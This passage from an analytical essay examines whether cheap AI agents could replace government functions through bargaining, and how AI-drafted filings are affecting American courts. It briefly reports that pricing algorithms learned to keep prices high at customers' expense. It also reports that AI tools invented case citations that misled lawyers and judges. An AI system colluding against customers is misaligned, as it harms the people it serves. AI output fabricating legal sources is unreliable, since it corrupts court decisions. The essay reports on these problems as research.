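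He also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, and making a coalition that blocks a project compensate everyone who loses as a result. Both ideas could work, but someone has to be able to collect the money from people who never agreed to pay, so this club would in effect be a small government.

A real government can override the veto. It could allow the night shift and pay each neighbour $55, which the factory could afford. Neighbours who mind less would gain $35, and the others would lose $25 without having consented. Large groups often have to choose between forcing some people to accept a loss and giving up a change that would benefit the group as a whole. Better AI negotiators don't remove that choice, because an agent loyal to its owner has the same reason to exaggerate as the owner does.

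There is a partial solution when people's losses are related. Noise that bothers one neighbour probably bothers the others, so their answers help to check each other. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a mediator that uses this correlation can reach efficient decisions in large groups. But in the simplest version of the paper's cheapest scheme, people who report being harmed receive money only if everyone reports being harmed, and the mediator must be able to absorb large swings in its payouts. Few neighbours would accept compensation on those terms. AI might help more by measuring the harm directly, for example with microphones in bedrooms, but then people would have to give up some privacy to get a deal.

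### Unequal rights and unequal agents

Bargaining also can't decide who starts with which rights. In the original noise example, the neighbours pay $30,000 if the factory has the right to make noise, and the factory pays if the neighbours have a right to quiet. If the neighbours are poor and can afford only $20 each, they can't buy silence. Yet the same people, given a right to quiet, might refuse $60 each to give it up. Which outcome economists would call efficient then depends on who held the right to begin with.

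Krier accepts this and calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let elected governments change them. This kind of bargaining system therefore can't replace a working democracy, because it depends on one.

He is less worried that some people will have better agents than others. He notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and says governments could give poorer people vouchers for AI agents, much as they pay for public defenders. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree in *The Coasean Singularity?* that software is cheap to copy, but point out that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its owner buys. If so, rich people and companies will pay more for agents when the stakes are high. Many people may also rely on agents supplied by the platform they are buying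 from. These can be convenient, but they may steer users towards whatever suits the platform, and platforms may shut out agents that users bring themselves.

Small differences in patience can matter a great deal. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each delay. If a dollar one round later is worth $\delta_1$ to the first proposer and $\delta_2$ to the other, the first proposer gets the share

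$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent for the factory and 10 percent for a neighbour. If the factory proposes first, it gets 92 percent of the gains. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make bargaining less hurried, since an agent can keep many negotiations going for months without taking up anyone's time. That should help people who now settle because they are tired, but it won't help a tenant who needs the money by Friday.

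The Rubinstein model may describe AI agents fairly well. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which language models haggled with considerable strategic skill, much as Rubinstein's model predicts. They also worry about people being able to choose how stubborn their agent is. Each side gains by sending an agent that seems less desperate for a deal, but if both do so, the agents may reject deals that would have made both sides better off.

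Evidence from other settings is mixed. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners, first in laboratory experiments and then in real markets, including German petrol. Agents can evidently cooperate with each other at the customer's expense. More encouragingly, Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel (2025) in which job seekers could do better when interviewed by an AI than by a human employer. They say that AI agents can already negotiate, though imperfectly, and that the overall effect on welfare is an open empirical question. However, a job interview or a two-party negotiation is very different from a bargain that any one of a thousand neighbours can veto.

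Lower transaction costs can also make it harder to tell who is serious, as in the labour market. AI lets people send out large numbers of tailored job applications, so employers have more to read and learn less from each one. A letter that took an evening to write used to show that the applicant wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to reintroduce costs deliberately, for instance by charging for each post. Complaints to a council could become less informative in the same way. When each complaint cost $40, only people with something serious at stake complained. The council would need another way to identify those people if the cost fell to $1.

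### Someone has to enforce the deal

A contract is worth little if the factory can take the neighbours' money and carry on making noise. Krier suggests that software could hold the payment until sensors show that the factory is quiet, and that agents could track who breaks promises. This should work for small, measurable promises. If the sensor is faulty or the factory disputes the reading, somebody still has to decide whether the factory kept its promise, and Krier considers courts that can enforce agreements indispensable.

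Market organisers have sometimes run their own courts. Coase describes the fairs of medieval England, whose organisers provided security and ran "courts of piepowder" to settle disputes on the spot when the government was weak. Modern stock and commodity exchanges also write detailed rules and punish members who break them. Exclusion is a serious threat because trading on the exchange is so valuable. A factory and its neighbours cannot enforce deals this way, because they have no such membership to lose and whoever breaks a deal remains next door.

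AI agents will also need some new legal institutions. Hadfield and Koh point out that a contract depends on knowing who made it, and that AI agents lack the registered identities that people and companies have. One solution is to register each agent to a person or firm that is liable for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea how it will do so. Another solution is to let agents own assets that a court can seize. Either way, governments would have to build new institutions before people could safely rely less on government.

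The hardest contract to enforce is one with the government itself. Whoever holds political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Acemoglu calls this the political Coase theorem problem. Krier replies that public prices and automated audits would make theft and bribery easier to see. That would help where voters or judges can act on what they see, but it wouldn't stop a ruler who is stronger than the rest of society from openly breaking the promise.

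### Which tasks AI could replace

The state tasks that look easiest to replace involve benefits that a provider can withhold from people who don't pay, such as parking, kerb space and the quality of taxi rides. Exclusion makes free-riding much less attractive, so private provision can work even for large groups. Disputes among a few people about something easy to measure, such as the volume of a bar's music after midnight, also look easy to settle without the state. In both cases, the government often stepped in because people couldn't afford to negotiate an agreement themselves, and cheap AI agents could let them do so.

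Clean air for a whole city is harder, because everyone breathes it whether they pay or not. AI can collect better information about what residents want, but somebody still needs the power to overrule the holdouts. Defence and protection against catastrophe have the same problem. As Krier says, nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. The state also has to decide who owns what, or agents have nothing definite to trade.

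On this evidence, premise 2 holds for much regulation but not for the core of government. High transaction costs help explain why a city licenses taxis. They don't explain why people need courts, elections or rights against the state, and lowering them would not make any of these less necessary. Courts might even have more work. If agents in a large city made a million small contracts a day and one in ten thousand ended in a dispute that software couldn't settle, judges would receive a hundred new cases a day.

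## Automated filings in the courts: what has been measured

If AI makes it easier to file lawsuits but not to decide them, claims could reach the courts faster than judges can decide them with care. Some writers compare this institutional overload to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. In February 2023, AI-written stories helped push submissions to the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* to five times the usual number, and the magazine temporarily stopped accepting them. American federal courts can't stop accepting cases in this way, and only Congress can give them more judges.

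A court's workload depends on how many cases it receives and how much work each one takes. If both rise by 20 percent, the court needs 44 percent more time. The quality of cases can also fall, with more of them groundless or relying on precedents that don't exist. Such cases don't always take more work, since a judge may need only an afternoon to dismiss a hopeless complaint. An overloaded court may fall behind, or its judges may keep up by taking less care.

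### More people suing without a lawyer

Most of the evidence comes from American federal courts, which publish data on every civil case. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million cases since 2005, along with 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log that record each motion, response and order. They excluded prisoners' petitions and mass litigation, such as suits over a faulty product.

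Self-represented ("pro se") litigants had accounted for about 11 percent of these cases for two decades. Their share was still 11.4 percent in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The official count in U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* gives nearly the same share as the 2025 figure, with 41,788 of 249,782 filings, or 16.7 percent.

Before 2023, self-represented cases averaged about 23,200 a year. The number of cases with lawyers has stayed roughly flat since then, so most of the increase in self-represented cases probably consists of additional lawsuits, not people doing without a lawyer they would once have hired. Nearly all of the increase comes from plaintiffs, which fits an explanation based on AI because plaintiffs, unlike defendants, choose whether to go to court. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before 2023.

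Shah and Levy use a simple model to predict which kinds of case should grow most. Suppose a lawyer costs $p$ and is worth $V$ to a litigant, counting both the better expected result and the effort saved. People hire a lawyer if $V$ is at least $p$. If AI reduces the value of a lawyer by $a$, people whose $V$ was only slightly above $p$ stop hiring one, and the self-represented share rises by about

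$$a \cdot f(p)$$

where $f(p)$ measures how many litigants were close to indifferent. The share should rise most where many people were already managing without a lawyer.

Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into two groups by how often, before AI, people represented themselves. The "simple" group includes civil rights (51 percent), foreclosure (31 percent) and employment discrimination (18 percent). The "complex" group includes insurance, product liability and patents, all at 5 percent or less. The self-represented share then rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one.

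This is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it looks. Dividing Shah and Levy's docket entries per court by their entries per case gives the number of cases per court. By mid-2025, self-represented cases had risen by about 88 percent in the simple group and 80 percent in the complex group. The self-represented share of complex cases changed little partly because it started low. Anything that made self-representation more common in both groups could produce much the same pattern.

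Some of the complex cases came from Vermont, where the role of AI is unusually clear. People waiting for green cards and other immigration decisions began asking the federal court there to order the immigration agency to decide. Self-represented cases in the district rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Applicants shared guides online, and one explained how to draft the petition with Microsoft Copilot and then pay a lawyer $150 to check it. Some applicants had waited two years or more for a routine decision, so their suits were hardly frivolous. Vermont added less than half a percentage point to the national share.

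*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami's law school, found a similar national increase across about 2.8 million filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards. The 16.94 percent is close to Shah and Levy's figure partly by coincidence, since theirs covers only 2025, while Cohen-Sasson's is an average over almost three years and counts only plaintiffs. In the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 22.3 percent.

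Before ChatGPT's release, the share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by about 3 points a year, with no significant jump at the release, as one would expect of a tool that people adopt gradually. The increase was largest in civil rights cases and in a mixed category called "other statutory". The share hardly changed in intellectual property cases, and it fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

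### Heavier cases

Self-represented cases are also generating more activity. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court from self-represented cases was 158 percent higher than the average before AI. Most of the increase came from a rise of about 87 percent in the number of cases. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3.

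Lawyers are filing more too. In cases with lawyers on both sides, entries per case rose 23 percent, from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy think this may reflect lawyers' use of AI. If each side can produce another motion with little effort, and the other side has to answer it, both may do more work without settling any more disputes.

Docket entries are only a rough measure of a judge's work, however, because a notice of a new hearing date and a long motion that takes a week to decide each count as one entry. The increase is also recent, as activity within each case began to climb only in 2025. For this reason, total entries from self-represented cases averaged 64 percent above the old level over the whole period from late 2022 to mid-2025.

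### Are the cases worse?

Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found little sign that easier drafting with AI had attracted weaker claims. An increase in weak claims would be expected, because people with strong ones already had more reason to sue. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of these cases before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and clear wins stayed below 1 percent.

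Because there were more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of the plaintiffs who settled presumably obtained money or other relief they would not have sought without AI. Others may have had weak claims that defendants paid to get rid of.

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that read like AI writing with complaints that don't, using 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants in civil rights and other statutory cases. The study scored each complaint on how little its sentences varied in length, how often it used words typical of AI writing, and how varied its vocabulary was, and used complaints from before ChatGPT to set a threshold for flagging. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

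The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others, but they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, and 48 percent ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39 percent of the rest. Their win rate was no better, though only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner, and plaintiffs won three. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may polish complaints without adding merit, or that chatbots may agree too readily when people describe their grievances.

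Flagged complaints may look worse even if they were just as good, because Cohen-Sasson could only examine the outcomes of finished cases. Flagged complaints tend to be more recent, since AI use has been growing. A case from the summer of 2025 appears in the comparison only if it ended within a few months, and cases that end so quickly are often dismissals.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges it but does not correct for it, so it could explain some or all of the gap. But Shah and Levy look at all self-represented cases together, and a minority of worse ones might not noticeably change the total.

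Invented citations are the clearest evidence that some filings have got worse. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of cases in which courts penalised people for AI errors. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports a total of more than 1,200, about 800 of them from American courts. The total is small next to the 40,000 self-represented cases that federal courts now receive each year, but it includes only errors that a judge noticed and punished.

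In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many other judges report that AI-assisted cases are easier to rule on. Judges save time when they can tell at once what the plaintiff is asking for, even if the case is weak and the plaintiff loses.

### Detecting AI in court documents

Shah and Levy also looked for AI-generated text in complaints. They took a random sample of 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. Because each year's sample was small, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be from 13 to 24 percent.

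The sample came from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents, so it contains too few complaints from self-represented plaintiffs. The sample shows that AI text has become common in federal complaints, but not how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI. Detecting AI text in a complaint also doesn't show whether the plaintiff would have sued without AI.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the reliance on a detector. It cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. False alarms seem the smaller worry here, because Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. But Shah and Levy had no similar check on how much AI text in court filings it missed.

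A November 2026 study by a Stanford team looked for signs of AI drafting in four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that these signs rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share was also over a third in San Francisco, and that these figures exclude debt collection cases.

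Self-represented litigants used AI at the highest rate. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share of their complaints in Santa Clara showing signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. The share for all complaints was not much higher than a third, so lawyers probably filed most of the AI-assisted ones.

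The Stanford team also found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings, so a user who guessed at the settings could report almost any result. Legal writing is difficult for detectors because it has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard phrases, which leaves fewer clues about who or what wrote it.

The team calibrated the detectors on documents whose origin it already knew. It used filings from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing. Its examples of AI writing were nearly 1,000 filings from Charlotin's database in which judges had found fake citations. The team combined these with a set of controls in a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A method called ScoreMix estimates how many new filings resemble the fake-citation filings more than they resemble the older ones.

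A simplified example with invented numbers shows why calibration helps. Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of the old filings, 80 percent of the known AI filings and 30 percent of the new ones. If $s$ is the share of new filings that used AI, then

$$0.05(1-s) + 0.80s = 0.30$$

which gives $s = 1/3$. With more sensitive settings, the detector might flag 20 percent of the old filings, 95 percent of the AI filings and 45 percent of the new ones. The raw figure has risen by half, but the same calculation still gives one third.

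The estimate depends on the examples used to calibrate it. People who file fake citations are careless, whereas someone who edits AI text thoroughly may produce a complaint that looks more like the older ones. That would make the estimate too low, and the Stanford team describes it as conservative. It could also be too high if people who draft without AI have started to write more like it.

Other detection figures are therefore better evidence of the trend in AI use than of its level. Shah and Levy's 18 percent, Cohen-Sasson's 13.9 percent and Stanford's one third come from different courts, filers and methods, so the differences between them mean little. But each study applied one method throughout, and AI use rose steeply in all of them.

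### Other reasons for busier courts

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to each new model at the same time, so there was no group of courts without AI for comparison. They also lack detailed data on who used it. They can only compare the courts with their own past, and another change after 2022, such as one in legal aid funding, might have had the same effect. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven".

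Georgetown Law objects that the research ignored older causes of self-representation, such as the economy. But Gough and Taylor Poppe found earlier that the self-represented share stayed near 11 percent from 1999 to 2018, including during the Great Recession. The milder economic troubles since 2022 therefore seem unlikely to have raised it by half. AI is the best available explanation for most of the increase up to 2025, given the timing, the concentration among plaintiffs and the spread across the country. How much of the increase it explains is still unknown.

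In 2026 a larger surge in filings began to hide the effect of AI. After the government adopted a policy of mandatory detention, detained immigrants filed habeas corpus petitions asking federal judges to release them. Nepyork's *31,357 Immigrants File Habeas Petitions to Challenge ICE Detention Over Six Months* gives the total from October 2025 to March 2026. At that rate, a year's petitions would be more than three times the whole increase in self-represented cases up to 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 11 such suits in Philadelphia from 2020 to 2024, 115 in 2025 and 168 in the first six weeks of 2026.

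Most of these petitions were filed after the 2025 fiscal year ended in September, so they can't explain the 16.8 percent. They are a more likely cause of the delays that judges have complained about since. The Law Reporters' *Immigration Detention Cases Overwhelm US Courts as Habeas Petitions Continue to Surge* (2026) describes civil cases waiting while judges deal with urgent petitions. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, called the workload "unlike anything I've experienced in my 20 years as a judge". Shah and Levy's simple group includes detained immigrants' petitions, so anyone who extends their study into 2026 will have to separate those petitions out.

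Total caseloads are an even poorer guide to the effect of AI. Federal civil filings fell by 26 percent in 2024 while self-represented cases were rising quickly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes the fall partly to the decline of a single mass lawsuit over earplugs.

State courts handle over 90 percent of American civil cases. Their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, which raises AI as a possible reason. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know for certain whether it is. AI is unlikely to have been the main cause so early, since only 1 percent of the federal complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from 2023 contained AI text. Contract disputes drove the increase, and many of those are suits by companies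 over unpaid debts.

### A queue with little slack

A small increase in cases can cause long delays if a court is already near its limit. Suppose a court receives 100 cases a year, 11 of them from self-represented litigants. If the other 89 stay constant and the self-represented share rises to 16.8 percent, the total becomes $89/0.832$, or about 107. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

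$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of cases that arrive each year and $\mu$ is the number the court could decide if it were always busy. If the court can decide 110, the average time rises from 0.10 years to 0.33 years, or from about five weeks to four months. Seven percent more cases more than triple the time. With a capacity of 120, the same increase would raise it only from 0.05 to 0.08 years.

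The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that one judge decides them one at a time. It also assumes that the time each case needs varies randomly, with the same average for every kind of case, that nobody settles or gives up while waiting, and that the judge never works faster under pressure. Finally, it assumes that the queue has reached a stable new length, which would take decades at this size.

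In this model, the share of cases that finish within 180 days eventually falls from 99 to 78 percent. But Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases from 2023 to 2025 finished at about the same rate as those from 2015 to 2019, whether measured at 90, 180 or 365 days. Their counts suggest that only about a third of these cases end within 180 days even in normal times. In a real lawsuit, the parties spend much of the time waiting for each other, so a longer wait for the judge may barely affect the total time.

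The absence of delay is harder to explain if cases now take more work. If each self-represented case took 38 percent more work, in line with the rise in docket entries, the court in the example would receive as much work each year as 114 cases used to require. It can handle only 110, so its backlog would grow without limit.

Real courts may have had more slack than this, or the extra entries may take judges very little time. Judges may also be keeping up by giving each case less attention, which would be institutional overload even though cases finish as quickly as before. None of these studies measured how carefully judges decide.

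## How courts can respond, and what each response costs

American federal courts have so far handled many more self-represented litigants without obvious delay, but they may slow down if filing keeps getting cheaper. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) argues that wider access to justice can make courts worse at delivering it. He calls fees, deadlines and standards of proof "legal thermostats" because judges and legislators adjust them when too many cases arrive. As a result, people who can at last afford to sue may have fewer legal grounds for doing so.

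Such responses have precedents. After a surge of prisoners' lawsuits in the early 1990s, Congress made prisoners exhaust the prison's own complaints process before suing. In 2013 the Supreme Court made it harder for workers to prove that an employer had retaliated against them, partly because an easier test might encourage frivolous claims. Arbel also cites Bert Huang's finding that a rise in administrative cases led to lighter scrutiny of civil appeals.

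One reply is that many of the new claims are valid, and people used to drop them because of the cost. By Arbel's figures, Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year, and low-income people get little or no legal help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. He describes a woman in Queens whose employers promised her $600 a week for housekeeping and paid $300. She said they had "stiffed" her, and a chatbot would point out that this was a breach of contract, which she may not have realized.

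On the other hand, ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a 2018 study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time. That figure probably leaves out settlements, which ended about a fifth of the quickly closed pre-AI cases that Shah and Levy examined. People can also lose a good case by missing a deadline. Courts need to spend less time on hopeless cases without turning away good ones, and none of the available responses fully achieves both.

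### Fees, page limits and stricter rules

A filing fee deters people who expect to gain less than it costs. Suppose the fee is $400, roughly what a federal court charges. Someone with a 5 percent chance of winning $5,000 expects $250 and doesn't file. Neither does someone with a 50 percent chance of winning $700, who expects $350, although that claim is ten times as likely to succeed. A person with an excellent claim but no savings can't file either. Courts can waive the fee for poor people, but then it no longer filters their claims. Still, a fee keeps working even as AI makes claims easier to draft, because AI doesn't make the fee easier to pay.

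Hurdles that require effort are less durable. Since two Supreme Court rulings in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has had to state facts that make the claim plausible. This stricter standard mainly hurt self-represented plaintiffs, who faced more dismissals. Arbel compares it to the "proof of work" that some cryptocurrencies require, because the effort of writing a good complaint used to show that the writer was serious. AI can now write a plausible complaint about almost anything, and may invent facts to make it more convincing.

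Page limits cap how much a judge has to read in each document. But AI makes the limits easy to meet because it is good at shortening text, and a litigant can still file ten short motions instead of one long one. The limits instead hurt people whose cases really are complicated.

### Sanctions and filing bans

Florida has one of the clearest systems of penalties. According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026), a rule on certifying AI use in filings took effect there on 15 June 2026. If a filing doesn't match what its signer certified, a court can reprimand the signer, award costs, strike the filing or dismiss the case. The rule covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

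Penalties have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. In August 2026, a Florida appeals court noted that Damien Charlotin's database listed 497 American cases in which lawyers had relied on AI hallucinations (*Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc*, 2026). Penalties can also fall on the wrong person. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which a lawyer protested that "only" 14 of 60 citations were hallucinations, and the court entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed the lawyers on both sides in June 2026.

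Self-represented people are in a harder position because many don't know that AI invents sources. In a speech about Canadian courts, Sookman (2026) said that judges hold these litigants to the same ethical standards as lawyers and reject their submissions. He found this understandable but thought it was creating further problems for them.

A court can also ban someone from filing without a lawyer's signature. On 18 November 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal imposed this ban on Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. According to Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, Jones had filed more than 70 documents in his case since April 2025, many of them written with AI. The clerk must now reject anything he submits unless a lawyer in good standing has signed it. The panel called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to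 the orderly administration of justice".

The ban seems reasonable, but it took a panel of judges to stop one man who had been filing about four documents a month. Courts impose bans after the damage is done, and each ban stops only one person. Bans also block any valid claims from banned litigants who can't afford a lawyer.

British Columbia's Court of Appeal has suggested a less demanding approach, in which judges answer fewer arguments. In an October 2026 ruling, Justice Susan Griffin warned that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who submit irrelevant AI-generated arguments, and won't always have time to explain why an argument is baseless. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Griffin did not identify any AI errors in that case. She was concerned about long, aggressive and incomprehensible filings in general, which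 no rule against fake citations would stop. Her view differs from that of the American judges who found AI-assisted complaints easier to rule on, but both could be right about different litigants.

Judges can keep up with filings that are easy to produce better by writing less in response than by imposing any penalty. But when a judge rejects an argument without explanation, the losing party can't tell whether the judge understood it.

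### Software that checks filings

Software could do some of the reading before a judge sees a case. The best evidence comes from Los Angeles, where companies that buy old debts and sue over them have overloaded the court. Only 6 percent of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company asks for a default judgment, and the court has to check that the company has met the legal requirements. The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year and spends about four minutes on each.

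In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. The court should have refused 4 percent of them outright, for example because the debt was too old, and reduced the amount in another 10 percent. The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements and quotes the passage behind each recommendation. In a randomised trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, half of them with the assistant. With it, students were on average 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster per requirement.

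Students with the assistant made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance of the debt. But they rejected only one more of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to justify rejection, 9 compared with 8 for the other students. Assisted students caught most of the software's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where unassisted students got the answer right. All the students had up to ten minutes per case, far more than the court's staff.

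Used like this, software doesn't keep anyone out of court and protects people who never appear there. But a reviewer who needs 25.9 percent less time per case can handle only about 35 percent more cases, which wouldn't be enough if filings doubled.

Letting software reject filings on its own would remove that limit but create a worse problem. If 4,000 of 10,000 complaints had merit and the software wrongly rejected 5 percent of those, 200 people would lose valid claims that no human had read. Companies that file thousands of cases could also test their drafts on similar software and revise them until they passed, which someone suing once would be less likely to do.

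### AI that helps judges

Arbel thinks the best answer is to give judges AI tools of their own, mainly to summarise documents and answer questions about them. Some judges already go further, telling Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that they use AI for first drafts of rulings, though not to decide who wins. Federal judges are more cautious. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30 percent of respondents used it for legal research and 1.8 percent to draft orders or opinions.

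The largest experiment took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot linked to about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, by randomly assigning 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 got the chatbot and training in how to use it, another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 got only the general course.

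Specific training led judges to use the chatbot far more. They sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who took the general course. In a typical district, where about 20 percent of judges had the chatbot and the training, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. The appeal rate fell very slightly, but it will take years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of these rulings.

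The increase may be too large to come from the chatbot alone. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have resolved nearly a third more cases, or about 36 extra a month. Yet they sent the chatbot only about 22 prompts a month. The judges were randomly assigned, but the court records cover whole districts, so something else may have changed in the districts with more trained judges. The evidence on quality is also limited. A GPT model rated the later of two rulings by the same judge as better in 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 percent for the control group. JudgeGPT is also a GPT model, so the ratings may reflect its style rather than the quality of the rulings.

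Only some AI tools save time. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. When the AI highlighted important passages, students took 30 percent less time with no loss of quality. Summaries, which Arbel recommends most, made no difference on their own.

Judges can also be misled by AI hallucinations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. One was Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who had blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. He later told the Senate that a law clerk had used an AI tool on the draft. Wingate withdrew the order, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the state's attorney general asked him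 to explain the errors publicly.

On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. Wingate's orders had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. Unlike a lawyer's fake citation, which wastes a court's time, a judge's can become part of a binding order.

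### AI decisions with human appeal

A more radical response is to let AI decide routine cases and keep human judges for appeals. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that 61 American federal judges had taken in an earlier study. In the test case, a passenger in a car accident had $750,000 in damages for pain and suffering. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the court had to decide which state's law applied.

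The earlier study varied where the accident happened, which party seemed more sympathetic, and whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a simple rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which in this test was the state where both parties lived.

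GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between the two possible answers. Sympathy did not sway GPT-5 or the judges. The same researchers' earlier *Judge AI* (2026) found that an older GPT model followed precedent in a war crimes appeal, while human judges tended to favour a sympathetic defendant.

Posner and Saran don't conclude that AI should replace judges. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been deliberate. Judges also sometimes bend a rule to avoid an unjust result, which may help the law develop and help the public accept it. The test was also easier than most real cases in one respect, since the facts were settled and the relevant law was attached. It didn't require deciding which witness was lying, which is a different skill.

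AI could decide cases as quickly as people could file them, but the queue might move to the appeal courts. If an AI made 100,000 rulings a year and 5 percent of the losers appealed, human judges would get 5,000 cases. If AI also wrote the appeals, half the losers might appeal, and the judges would get 50,000. Restricting appeals would limit the judges' caseload, but many people would never get a human decision. If a single model decided every case, it would repeat any mistake about a law in every case where that law applied.

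### Simpler law and more judges

Simpler rules make cases quicker for everyone. In debt cases, New York lets defendants respond by ticking boxes on a form, although one box is for invoking "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay that few of them will know. But simple rules give rough results. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where a crash happened, so two Nebraskans who crash just inside Kansas are subject to Kansas's limit on damages. Simplification can keep up with cheap filings where it removes the dispute. For example, nobody in Vermont would need to sue the immigration agency over delays if it made its decisions on time.

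Adding judges would keep the courts open to everyone, but it would cost money. Arbel calculates that diverting all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid to the federal courts, which cost $9.4 billion a year, would increase their funding by at most 30 percent, and he thinks litigation could double. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful, and suggest in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that governments could tax legal services or the investors who finance lawsuits. Even so, each new judge adds a fixed amount of capacity, while the cost of filing keeps falling. A large expansion would also let one president choose many judges at once.

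### Will cheap drafting make justice cheaper?

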